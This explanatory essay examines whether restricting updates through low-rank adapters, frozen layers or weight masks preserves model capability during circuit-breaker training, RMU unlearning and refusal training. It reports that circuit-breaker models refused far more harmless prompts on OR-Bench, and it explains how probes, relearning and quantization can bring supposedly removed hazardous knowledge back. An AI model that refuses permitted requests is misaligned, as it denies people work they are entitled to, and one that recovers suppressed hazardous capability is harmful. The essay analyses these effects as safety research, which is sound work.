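# Restricting trainable parameters to preserve capability in safety training

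## Retain losses, frozen weights and low-rank updates

After ordinary training, a language model often has abilities its developers don't want it to have, such as detailed knowledge of pathogens or software exploits. Circuit-breaker training and machine unlearning are safety methods that train the model further on examples of the unwanted material until its internal processing of that material changes. The model uses the same internals for everything else it does, so this training also tends to reduce its skill at mathematics, coding or ordinary conversation.

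Developers usually guard against that loss of capability by adding to the training objective a retain loss, a term that penalises change on ordinary text. They can also train only a few layers, a sparse selection of weights, or a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. Researchers disagree about what this restriction achieves. Some think a small update preserves other abilities simply because it is small. Sceptics think the unwanted ability stays in the network, suppressed but recoverable through later training. One can also argue that the choice of which weights to change matters more than their number.

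### Layers, weights and activations

A large language model is a stack of layers. *Where to Adapt Matters* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a layer as one complete Transformer block, the unit that current language models repeat, often several dozen times. Text enters the stack as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer transforms these vectors and passes the results to the next layer. The vectors between and inside the layers are the model's internal activations, which many papers call hidden states or representations.

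Most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication. The standard design has four weight matrices in the attention part, which moves information between tokens, and two in the MLP, which processes each token separately. A matrix W multiplies the incoming activation h to give the output Wh. These matrices contain nearly all of the model's weights.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. A loss function turns the model's behaviour on a batch of examples into one number, the gradient gives the direction to move each weight to lower that number, and the optimiser moves the weights a small step. In full fine-tuning, every weight may move. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, pointed out that the accumulated change therefore contains as many numbers as the model itself, 175 billion for GPT-3. They designed low-rank adapters to save memory, since full fine-tuning requires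 storing a separate copy of the model for every task. The idea that adapters might also protect a model's other abilities came later.

### The forget set and the retain set

Unlearning needs two collections of text. The forget set holds examples of the behaviour or knowledge to remove (in circuit-breaker training its name is the circuit breaker set). The retain set holds benign examples on which the model should stay as it was. Most methods then minimise a sum, which *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) writes in essentially this form:

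L = L_forget + α·L_retain

The coefficient α is zero or positive and sets how much forgetting the developer will give up to avoid a given amount of change on the retain set. L_retain is typically the ordinary training loss on benign text, while L_forget varies far more. *WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for choosing which weights to update during unlearning, compares three versions of L_forget that act on the model's outputs. Gradient ascent flips the sign of the training loss, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. Negative preference optimisation treats the forget-set answers as ones a user would reject, and preference optimisation trains the model towards a substitute answer such as "I don't know". Other methods act on activations. Representation Rerouting, the circuit-breaker recipe, turns activations on harmful text away from their original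 direction, and RMU pushes activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector.

When α is zero, the update depends only on the forget set. Jia and colleagues note that gradient ascent without a retain loss has badly degraded the models' general ability. This happens because the training loss on the forget set can rise without limit, and it rises whether a weight change removes a fact or ruins the model's grammar.

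A model can lose capability even when it is trained with a retain loss. Jia and colleagues used one at full strength when they fine-tuned all the weights of Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, still fell from 58.2% to 44.6% under gradient ascent and to 37.5% under negative preference optimisation. One reason is that the loss penalises change only on the examples in the retain set, so it does not protect abilities that none of those examples exercise. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* therefore measures the damage on a separate utility set, independent of the retain set. Suitable retain data may also be unavailable. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2025), in *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation*, observe that people who fine-tune a model often have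 no access to its original training data.

Restricting the update requires no benign data, which is much of its appeal. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes frozen parameters as an implicit structural constraint, unlike methods that have an explicit objective against forgetting.

### Three ways to restrict an update

**Low-rank adapters.** LoRA leaves a weight matrix W of size d×k frozen and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, B of size d×r and A of size r×k:

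W' = W + (α/r)BA

The α in this formula is a fixed scaling constant, unrelated to the loss coefficient α above. Developers set the rank r far below d and k. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so W' initially equals W.

For a square matrix of width 4,096, a common size, full fine-tuning can change 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-16 adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.78% as many. After training, a developer can add the product of the adapter's two matrices to W and discard the adapter, leaving a matrix of the original size. The freeze therefore applies only during that training run, and anyone who later fine-tunes the released weights can change all of them.

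Rank has a concrete meaning here. Bini, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *DeLoRA*, write the product BA as a sum of r pieces, each built from one column b of B and one row a of A. A piece measures how much of the incoming activation lies along a and adds that multiple of b to the output. A rank-16 adapter can therefore respond to 16 independent input directions and no more. Full fine-tuning typically spreads wider. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, examined the change that full safety fine-tuning made to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and found a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. (Stable rank is a count of directions that discounts the faint ones: the sum of the squared singular values of a matrix, divided by the largest of them.)

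A developer can train only a few layers and freeze the rest. Hu and colleagues used this as one of their baselines, training only the last two layers of GPT-2. Any weight in the chosen layers can change unless the developer adds another restriction. Pang and colleagues also limit the update's rank, putting LoRA adapters only in layers whose output vectors point in a noticeably different direction from their input vectors.

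Training only a few layers can still involve many parameters. The four attention matrices in a single layer of width 4,096 contain about 67 million weights, while rank-16 adapters on the same four matrices in every layer of a 32-layer model contain about 17 million.

**A mask over individual weights.** A mask m is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight. Jia and colleagues write the resulting model as

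m⊙θ + (1 − m)⊙θ₀

where θ is the trainable set of weights, θ₀ the original set, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Where the mask is 1 the weight may move, and where it is 0 the original value stands. In practice each training step multiplies the gradient by the mask. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, stress that this leaves the loss function as it was and only determines which weights respond to it. There are many rules for filling in the mask. The one in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* (2021) takes the weights with the largest Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly the model's predictions depend on each weight, and keeps the same selection for many training steps.

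An update that is small under one kind of restriction can be large under another. A mask that leaves only the 4,096 diagonal entries of the matrix above trainable permits an update of rank 4,096, the maximum. A rank-one adapter has 8,192 trainable parameters and can change all 16.8 million entries.

### What a restriction limits

If ΔW is the difference between the trained matrix and the original matrix W, an activation h that used to produce Wh now produces Wh + ΔW·h. The matrix's output on a benign input therefore stays nearly the same only if ΔW·h is near zero. That depends on both the update and the activation, so the number of trainable weights alone does not determine it.

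A two-dimensional example shows that limiting the number of trainable parameters does not limit how far an update can shift a layer's output. Suppose ΔW has a 10 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so it multiplies the first coordinate of an activation by 10 and adds the result to the first coordinate of the output. The activation (3, 4) has length 5, and the update shifts its output by (30, 0), a distance of 30. The activation (0, 5) has the same length, but the update does not shift its output. This ΔW has rank one, sits in one matrix of one layer, and has a single nonzero entry, so it would satisfy all three restrictions at their strictest. If benign text produces activations like (3, 4), the damage is still severe. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 would increase the shift to 3,000 without changing the rank.

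Rank limits the number of directions in a weight update, the choice of layers limits its location, and a mask limits the number of entries it changes, but none of them limits its size. Wang and colleagues make the same point with a first-order estimate of forgetting, in which the rise in loss on old data is roughly the average, over old examples, of ΔW·h weighted by how sensitive the loss is to the matrix's output. A shift in a direction that the rest of the network does not use is therefore harmless too. Wang and colleagues bound the size of the update separately, as do Bini and colleagues, who observe that in ordinary LoRA the strength of each step is proportional to the learning rate, so a high enough rate can overwrite what the model knew.

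Still, there is reason to expect low rank to give some protection. A rank-16 update to a matrix of width 4,096 leaves at least 4,080 independent directions in which ΔW·h is zero. An activation in a random direction would have, on average, only 0.4% of its squared length in the 16 directions that the update affects.

The weak step is assuming random directions. Real activations are concentrated in some directions much more than others, and training does not choose its 16 directions at random. Wang and colleagues' gradient formula for LoRA implies that each training example changes the rows of A by multiples of that example's own activation. In unlearning, the adapter therefore comes to respond to directions that the forget set and any retain set use, and whether benign text also uses them has to be tested. Null-space projection methods try to prevent this overlap by limiting the update to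 directions that benign inputs hardly use. In *On Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Decomposition-Based Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Ahmad, Zheng and Cao (2026) trained models on one task after another and found that methods which confine updates to small, shared subspaces often suffer interference between the tasks.

Freezing the original weights does not ensure that LoRA preserves a model's knowledge. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), makes the common claim that LoRA retains knowledge because it preserves those weights. But the model computes with W + ΔW, so a large ΔW·h can change its output even though W is intact. When Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with adapters in every layer, its average score on three commonsense benchmarks dropped from 59.1 to 43.8. LoRA alone can therefore do substantial harm,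 but the study did not include full fine-tuning for comparison, so it is unclear whether an unrestricted update would have done more.

### Two questions and how to test them

Finding that a restricted update preserves benign behaviour gives no evidence about how deep the intervention goes.

The basic way to test whether an intervention preserves benign behaviour is to run a set of benchmarks before and after it. The score afterwards is the model's utility. Jia and colleagues use MMLU for the hazardous-knowledge experiments. Xue and Mirzasoleiman, who focus on reasoning, use competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and programming problems. A benchmark detects damage only to the skills it tests, so the choice of benchmarks can make an intervention look better or worse than it is.

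The other test is to give the model harmless requests and count how many it refuses. Ability benchmarks can miss these refusals, since a model may keep all its knowledge of chemistry and still refuse to answer a question about cleaning products. Refusals therefore have to go in separate columns. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation suite for models that handle images as well as text, uses the refusal rate as one measure of forgetting and the refusal rate on safe questions as a measure of utility.

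The depth of an intervention is the extent to which it removes a capability rather than blocking it. It does not refer to a layer's position in the network. A model that has stopped answering questions about a pathogen may have lost the knowledge, or may still hold all of it in its activations without expressing it in its output. *Erase at the Core* (2026) calls the second condition superficial forgetting. Low scores on the forget set are consistent with either condition and, as Chen and colleagues add, with a model that has become worse at everything.

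Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, score the depth of unlearning from 0 to 1. They run the original model on a forget-set text, replace its activations at one layer with those of the unlearned model, and record how far the probability of the correct answer falls. If it hardly falls, the transplanted activations still carry the knowledge. They then divide by the fall they get from a model that never saw the forget set, and average over the layers that hold the knowledge. On 60 small models, half trained with the forget data and half without, the score separated the two groups almost perfectly (0.971, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.722 for a standard measure of overlap between the model's answers and the true ones. The method requires a reference model trained without the forget set. Lee and colleagues could train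 one because their forget set concerned fictional authors, but retraining a large model from scratch without biology is impractical, so most studies of hazardous knowledge rely on cruder tests.

One of these is the probe, in which the tester freezes the unlearned model and trains a simple classifier, usually linear, to read the supposedly missing information from its activations. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) did this with image classifiers and found that the forgotten class was still easy to recover after several unlearning methods had reduced accuracy on it to zero. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model can use it. A probe also needs a baseline, such as a network that has never seen the class. On a ten-class dataset, Habbati and colleagues recovered a forgotten class from an unlearned network's internal features about 52 percentage points more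 often than from such a baseline. On a hundred-class dataset the gap nearly vanished, because even the baseline network had features that distinguished the class.

A relearning test briefly fine-tunes the model on forget-set material, or something close to it, and measures how fast the capability returns. This is the closest test to what an attacker with the weights would do. Because fine-tuning on the forget set would teach the material to any model, the useful measure is how much faster the unlearned model learns it than a model that never learned it before. Lee and colleagues fine-tune both models for one pass through the forget set and compare their gains.

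Quantization, finally, stores each weight with fewer bits, commonly 4 instead of 16, by rounding it to the nearest of a few permitted values. Companies use it to save memory, but it also tests how deep unlearning goes. As *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) explains, fine-tuning can encode forgetting in weight changes so small that rounding erases them. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change is lost. The typical procedure, used in *KUDA* (2026), another unlearning method, is to round the unlearned model to 8 and to 4 bits and repeat the original measurements without further training. Rounding to 4 bits also reduced some general ability there, so the repeated measurements have to include the benign benchmarks. Otherwise, a capability that stays absent after rounding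 may be absent only because rounding made the model worse overall.

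## What circuit breakers and RMU leave frozen

Much of the later work on restricted updates starts from two methods published in 2024, Representation Rerouting (RR) and RMU. Both change a model's activations on dangerous text, train only part of the model and use a retain loss, and their developers reported little loss of general ability. How much the freezing contributed to that result depends on which weights stayed frozen and why.

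### How Representation Rerouting works

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduces representation rerouting (RR) to address a weakness of refusal training. A model trained to refuse can still write the harmful answer, so an attacker who gets past the refusal gets the answer. RR acts on the activations that occur while the model processes harmful text, whatever prompt led to it.

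An uncensored language model wrote the harmful requests and answers in the circuit breaker set. The retain set combined ordinary instructional conversations with XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that over-cautious models tend to refuse. Because Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's eight-billion-parameter chat model, already refused most harmful requests, the researchers added examples of proper refusals to the retain set and included harmful answers without the requests that would normally have triggered a refusal.

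Training uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one with LoRA adapters. At each step both copies read a batch from each set. Write h for an activation in the frozen copy and h′ for the same activation in the adapted copy. The rerouting loss on the circuit breaker batch is

L_s = ReLU( h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖) )

and the retain loss on the benign batch is

L_r = ‖h − h′‖₂

The fraction in the first formula is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If h is (3, 4), an adapted activation of (4, −3) brings the loss to zero, and moving on to (−3, −4) doesn't lower it further. Stretching the activation to (6, 8) leaves the loss at 1, because the direction is unchanged. The retain loss, by contrast, penalises any change in direction or length.

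The total loss is c_s·L_s + c_r·L_r, with coefficients that change over the T steps of training:

c_s = α(1 − t/2T)  and  c_r = α·t/2T

Zou and colleagues trained for 150 steps, with α set to 10 for Llama-3 and 5 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size. The coefficients below are for Llama-3, and those for Mistral are half as large.

| Step | Rerouting coefficient c_s | Retain coefficient c_r |
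| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.97 | 0.03 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 150 | 5 | 5 |

The two coefficients add up to α, so α scales the whole loss rather than setting the balance between forgetting and retaining, as it did in the general formula for unlearning. Averaged over the run, rerouting gets about three quarters of the weight. A weak retain term at the start makes sense because the adapter initially has no effect, so the two copies agree. The coefficients are equal at the end, but the two terms may still differ in influence, because the cosine loss can't exceed 1 while the distance in the retain loss has no upper limit.

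### Which weights RR trains

In the language-model experiments, the rerouting loss applied to activations at layers 10 and 20, and every linear layer in transformer layers 0 through 20 had an adapter. Training took 20 minutes on a single GPU with batches of 16. The paper doesn't give the adapters' rank. LLM-GAT published its own circuit-breaker versions of Llama-3 with "lora-16-16" in their names, which presumably means rank 16 and a scaling constant of 16. At rank 16, the adapters for Llama-3-8B would have about 27.5 million trainable parameters, compared with about 4.6 billion parameters in the matrices they modify.

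Both models have 32 layers, so layers 21 to 31 had no adapters. Freezing these layers adds only a weak restriction. Activations at layer 20 do not depend on later layers, so the rerouting loss has zero gradient with respect to their weights and would not change them even in full fine-tuning. The low rank of the update in the first 21 layers is the restriction that matters in these experiments.

An adapter may also have little effect in some of the layers it is attached to. When Zou and colleagues fed Llama-3 the opening of a harmful answer, they found that the activations changed dramatically from layer 10 onwards but not substantially at layer 5, even though layers 0 to 5 were trainable.

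The circuit breaker experiments restricted the trainable layers much more tightly in LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that handles images. The rerouting loss applied at layer 16, and only layers 14 to 16 had adapters. Layers 0 to 13 also influence layer 16, so adapters there could also have been trained. The image encoder and the component that connects it to the language model stayed frozen. After training, the score on MMMU, a test of multimodal understanding, went from 34.7 to 34.2, and the score on a visual chat benchmark went from 79.2 to 79.3. Under attack with adversarial images, the share of harmful requests the model complied with fell from 91.0% to 14.3%.

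Adapters in three layers were therefore enough to produce a strong effect with little measured damage. This doesn't show that training three layers preserves more capability than training 21 would, because the model, training data and loss layer all differed from those in the text-only experiments.

### The stated reason for LoRA

Zou and colleagues explain in one sentence of an appendix that they chose LoRA over training the weights directly for "greater stability and improved retention performance". This claim bears directly on whether restricting trainable parameters preserves capability. It may well reflect what they saw while developing the method, but the paper has no experiment that supports it.

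The ablations (experiments that change one component at a time) vary the data and the losses. One adds harmful answers to the circuit breaker set without the requests that prompted them, a second drops the refusal examples from the retain set, a third replaces the rerouting loss with alternatives, and a fourth trains on a single category of harm. None compares LoRA with full fine-tuning or varies the rank or the set of adapted layers.

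The loss ablation gives some indirect evidence. On Mistral, replacing the cosine loss with RMU's loss cut the average success rate of attacks from 7.0% to 2.8%. It also lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation that another language model grades out of 10, from 7.5 to 7.1. So how much capability a model keeps depends on the loss, even when the rest of the training recipe is the same. I would not read more than that into a difference of 0.4 points on one model.

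### What RR preserved and what it did not

Scores on standard benchmarks fell slightly or not at all. Llama-3's MT-Bench score went from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard's six tests of knowledge and reasoning went from 68.8 to 68.3. Mistral went from 7.60 to 7.53 on MT-Bench and stayed at 65.4 on the leaderboard. The average attack success rate, taken over nine kinds of attack and a no-attack baseline, fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral.

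Some individual scores changed more than the averages did. HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a passage, fell by about two points for both models (78.6 to 76.8 for Llama-3, 84.8 to 82.6 for Mistral). Mistral's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 42.9 to 44.1, which is why its overall average did not change.

Refusals of harmless requests increased more clearly. Zou and colleagues tested the models on 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With circuit breakers, Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%. For the models with circuit breakers, the count included both answers with the usual phrases of refusal and answers with abnormally high perplexity (text to which a language model assigns very low probability), because these models often produce gibberish when the circuit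 breakers activate.

These rates are still low compared with the 10.6% of a Mistral model trained against attacks, or the 20.6% of Claude 3 Opus. But *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, an outside check of the method, found that refusals rose from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a harder test made up of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. The retain set had included similar questions from XSTest, so neither the adapter nor the retain loss reliably protected benign requests close to the forbidden material.

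### How RMU works

RR developed out of RMU. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU together with a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, but applied RMU only to biology and cybersecurity. The forget set was research papers and GitHub passages on the hazardous topics, and the retain set was Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles.

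RMU also compares an updated copy of the model with a frozen one, but it gives activations on hazardous text a definite destination. Before training, it draws a random vector u of length 1, which then stays fixed. The two losses, averaged over tokens, are

L_forget = ‖h′ − c·u‖²  on the forget set

L_retain = ‖h′ − h‖²  on the retain set

and the total is the usual sum, with α weighting the retain loss. The constant c sets the length of the target. RR's cosine loss is indifferent to length, whereas RMU deliberately uses it. Li and colleagues found that larger activations in the earlier layers made it hard for later layers to process the hazardous text.

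In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues called the method Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT) and derived its direction from keywords about the hazardous topics. For the conference version, they renamed it RMU, chose the direction at random, and reduced the WMDP benchmark from 4,157 questions to 3,668. Even the original models' scores differ between the two versions, so scores from one should not be compared with scores from the other. The scores below are for RMU, before and after unlearning. Random guessing scores 25% on both WMDP and MMLU.

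| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

### Why RMU trains three layers

RMU computes both losses at a single layer ℓ and updates only layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ. The value of ℓ was 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral, and 15 for Yi-34B. Li and colleagues trained only the MLPs in those layers, reasoning that MLPs encode the model's knowledge.

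They trained only three layers to save memory. Training requires a gradient, and usually some extra optimiser data, for every weight that may change, so training fewer layers makes it possible to unlearn on larger models. They reported that three layers were sufficient in practice, but did not claim that training three preserved general ability better than training more. They also suspected that such a local change might obscure the knowledge more than remove it.

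The MLPs in the three layers of Zephyr-7B that RMU updates contain about 528 million weights, about 19 times as many as the rank-16 adapters that RR trains in 21 layers of Llama-3. RMU also puts no limit on the rank of the change.

The layers after ℓ stay frozen too, but as with RR, this follows from where the loss is computed. Everything after layer 7 depends on the activations that leave it, so if those activations are unchanged on some benign text, the frozen later layers produce the same output. A retain loss at one layer can therefore protect the rest of the computation, but only on text where it keeps those activations unchanged.

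Li and colleagues set the coefficient on the retain loss very high, at 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, 350 for Yi-34B and 1,600 for Mixtral. For Zephyr-7B, the target vector had length 6.5, which is 42.25 when squared. With a coefficient of 1,200, a retain loss of just 0.035 adds about as much to the total loss as a forget loss of 42.25, so even a slight drift on Wikitext raised the total substantially.

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) also used RMU on Zephyr-7B, keeping the original layers but changing the coefficients. They computed the loss at layer 7 and trained layers 5, 6 and 7 throughout. To remove selected MMLU subjects, they used a forget coefficient of 2 and a retain coefficient of 16. For a dataset about the years of world events, they used 0.25 and 1. For a variant of RMU that splits the hazardous-knowledge set into parts, each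 with its own random vector, they used 1 and either 16 or 32. The retain loss thus had between 4 and 32 times the weight of the forget loss, compared with 1,200 times in the original recipe for the same model.

General accuracy still held up fairly well. Standard RMU on hazardous knowledge lowered MMLU accuracy from 58% to 57%, as measured on the original developers' released model, which Qian and colleagues used for this case. Removing MMLU subjects lowered accuracy on the retained subjects from 59% to 55%. However, the researchers considered only models whose accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 10%, so these figures partly reflect that selection. The settings do show that holding the trained layers constant did not determine how strong the retain loss had to be.

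### Damage near the forgotten topic

RMU can reduce accuracy in neighbouring subjects much more than it reduces overall MMLU accuracy. Li and colleagues found that accuracy in college biology held up, but accuracy in virology and computer security fell sharply. In a separate experiment, they used RMU to remove knowledge of law from Zephyr-7B. Accuracy fell from 56.7% to 27.8% on the targeted law questions and from 71.3% to 37.0% on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep. Overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.6% to 54.5%.

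The choice of retain set helps explain this. Li and colleagues had collected benign biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better when the retain set differed clearly in content from the forget set, because similar text tended to reteach the model the removed material. With Wikitext as the retain set, little in the training objective distinguished hazardous virology from introductory virology, and freezing most of the model did not make up for that.

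### Two protections at once

A low-rank update doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its capabilities. Li and colleagues compared RMU with LLMU, an earlier unlearning method that trains on the model's outputs, which they ran with LoRA and a loss term for normal text. On Zephyr-7B, LLMU lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 44.7% and the MT-Bench score from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible, while accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell only from 63.7% to 59.5%. RMU, with no limit on rank, did far better on all three. But the two methods also differ in their forget losses, the weight they give to benign text and the layers they train, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

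The same problem affects the main results of RR and RMU. Each combines a restricted update with a retain loss, and the published scores are for the combination. Separating their effects would take at least four training runs on the same model with the same forget loss: restricted and full updates, each with and without the retain loss, compared at an equal level of forgetting. Without those runs, we can't tell how much the adapter helped limit RR's drop on MT-Bench to 0.05 points.

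## The view that a small update protects capability by itself

Refusal training allows a cleaner test of restricted updates than circuit breakers or RMU because researchers have run it without any retain loss, both on all weights and with LoRA. The LoRA runs kept far more of the models' measured ability. This is the best evidence that a small update protects capability by itself, but it comes from a different kind of intervention. Refusal training teaches a model to write refusals, while circuit breakers and RMU act directly on its activations.

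### The safety tax

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Learning to do this tends to weaken a model's earlier safety training, so developers often add a second round of safety training afterwards. Huang, Hu and colleagues measured how much capability a model loses in this second round in *Safety Tax* (2025). They fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal, a dataset of 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a short fixed thought and an immediate refusal. The dataset contains no benign examples, and training ran for five epochs (passes through the data).

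The table gives percentages. AIME and MATH500 are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat model before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Reasoning model after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
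| Reasoning model after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

After ten minutes of refusal training on eight GPUs, the model scored lower than the chat model its developers had started from. Training on SafeChain, a dataset with long chains of reasoning about safety, lowered its scores less, but it gave harmful answers far more often than after refusal training. Two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models each lost about 15 points on GPQA after DirectRefusal.

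Huang and colleagues named this loss the safety tax. The problem is still open, and *SAVeR²* (2026) is a recent attempt to avoid it. It defines the tax as the fall in reasoning performance from the original model to the safety-trained one, or zero if performance does not fall. For DirectRefusal on s1.1-32B, the tax is 30.9 points. The definition covers any fall in score, including one caused by the model refusing to answer the benchmark's questions.

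### The argument from surplus directions

Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute the loss of reasoning ability to unnecessary changes to the weights. They cite earlier experiments in which a single direction in a model's activations largely controlled whether it refused, and others that traced safety behaviour to a low-rank part of the weights. After full fine-tuning, they measured updates with a stable rank of 40 to 100. If refusal needs so few directions, these updates change many others unnecessarily, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that reasoning depends on some of those. An adapter that can change only one direction per matrix should therefore teach refusal without damaging reasoning.

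They tested this on three open reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training smaller models on the output of its R1 model: Qwen versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama version with 8 billion. They again trained on DirectRefusal, with no retain set. Full fine-tuning ran for five epochs and LoRA for ten, and they tested the model after every epoch. Except when studying the adapter's configuration, they used rank 1 and put adapters only in the MLPs.

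To measure safety, they gave the models the 310 forbidden requests in StrongREJECT and requests from BeaverTails, which covers 14 categories of harm. Another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the answers. To measure reasoning, they used AIME, GPQA and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and averaged accuracy over eight attempts at each question.

LoRA made all three models about as safe as full fine-tuning did on both safety tests, while their reasoning scores stayed close to those of the original models. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some reasoning tests. The 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on the programming problems and AIME, as did the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME. The paper presents these results as scatter plots without a table of scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly.

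### How small the update can be

Most of the configuration tests used the 14-billion-parameter model. For each configuration, Xue and Mirzasoleiman took the checkpoints from all ten epochs and kept those that no other checkpoint beat on both safety and reasoning. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off on AIME and close to the best on GPQA. Adding adapters to the attention matrices made little difference.

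The MLP in this model has three matrices. The gate and up projections widen the activation, and the down projection returns it to its original width. Adapting only the up projection worked about as well as adapting all three, and better on the programming problems. Adapting only the down projection was noticeably worse.

The researchers then adapted the up projection in 16 of the model's 48 layers. Adapting layers 17–32 gave a better trade-off than adapting layers 5–20 or 25–40. It matched adapting every layer on AIME and GPQA but did slightly worse on programming. At rank 1, this configuration has about 300,000 trainable parameters, or roughly 0.002% of the model.

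These results show that a tiny update is enough to teach refusal. They don't show that refusal is one-dimensional, because rank 1 is a limit on each matrix, and a model with 48 layers and three adapted matrices in each can change in 144 separate directions. A simpler explanation for why a tiny update is enough is that the training data contains little information.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that ordinary fine-tuning data contains at most about one bit of information per token, and cites earlier work showing that networks can store about two bits per parameter. A dataset of 1,000 refusals, each 100 tokens long, would then hold at most about 100,000 bits, while 300,000 parameters could store about 600,000. Thinking Machines also found that rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning when models learned mathematics by reinforcement learning,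 which provides only about one bit of information per attempt. Mathematical reasoning is a complex skill, so the rank that training needs may depend more on the amount of information in the data than on the complexity of the behaviour.

### A linear model of forgetting

Xue and Mirzasoleiman support their experiments with a simplified mathematical model in which a single matrix W must perform two tasks. The base task stands for reasoning and the fine-tuning task for refusal. The correct matrix is Θ_base for the base task and Θ_ft for the fine-tuning task. Each task's inputs lie mainly in that task's own set of directions, with faint noise in all other directions, and the correct output depends only on the part of the input in the task's own directions.

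Training starts at W = Θ_base and minimises the squared error on the fine-tuning task alone. The researchers scale both tasks so that the correct outputs have the same average squared size, C. A model that always outputs zero therefore has a loss of C, so C is a natural threshold for having lost a task completely.

According to the first theorem, full fine-tuning converges to zero loss on the fine-tuning task and a loss of at least C on the base task. Fine-tuning inputs contain a little noise in the directions that the base task uses. Any response to that noise is an error, so training keeps shrinking the weights that respond to those directions until none of the base-task capability remains.

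The second theorem gives the condition for LoRA to learn the new task at all. With rank r,

L_ft ≥ C·(1 − r/intdim(Θ_ft))

whenever the right-hand side is positive. Here intdim, the intrinsic dimension, is the stable rank of the correct matrix. If refusal had an intrinsic dimension of 10, a rank-1 adapter could not bring the loss below 90% of C.

The third theorem is about protection. Suppose the rank is at least r_ft, the number of directions needed to represent the fine-tuning task exactly, and call the excess Δ = r − r_ft the overshoot. Then, apart from terms that vanish as the noise becomes small, the adapter learns the new task perfectly and

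L_base ≤ C·Δ/intdim(Θ_base)

If the adapter has no more directions than the new task needs, it uses all of them on that task and the base task survives. Each spare direction erases the strongest remaining direction of the base task, because this removes the most error from noise. If the base task is spread over many directions, each spare direction erases only a small share of it.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran simulations with base tasks of three intrinsic dimensions. For an overshoot of 3, the bound works out as follows.

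| Intrinsic dimension of the base task | Bound on the base loss at Δ = 3 | Ranks that worked for both tasks in simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 118.5 | 3/118.5, or 2.5% of C | a wide range |
| 15.5 | 3/15.5, or 19% of C | a narrow range |
| 1.2 | 3/1.2, or 250% of C | none |

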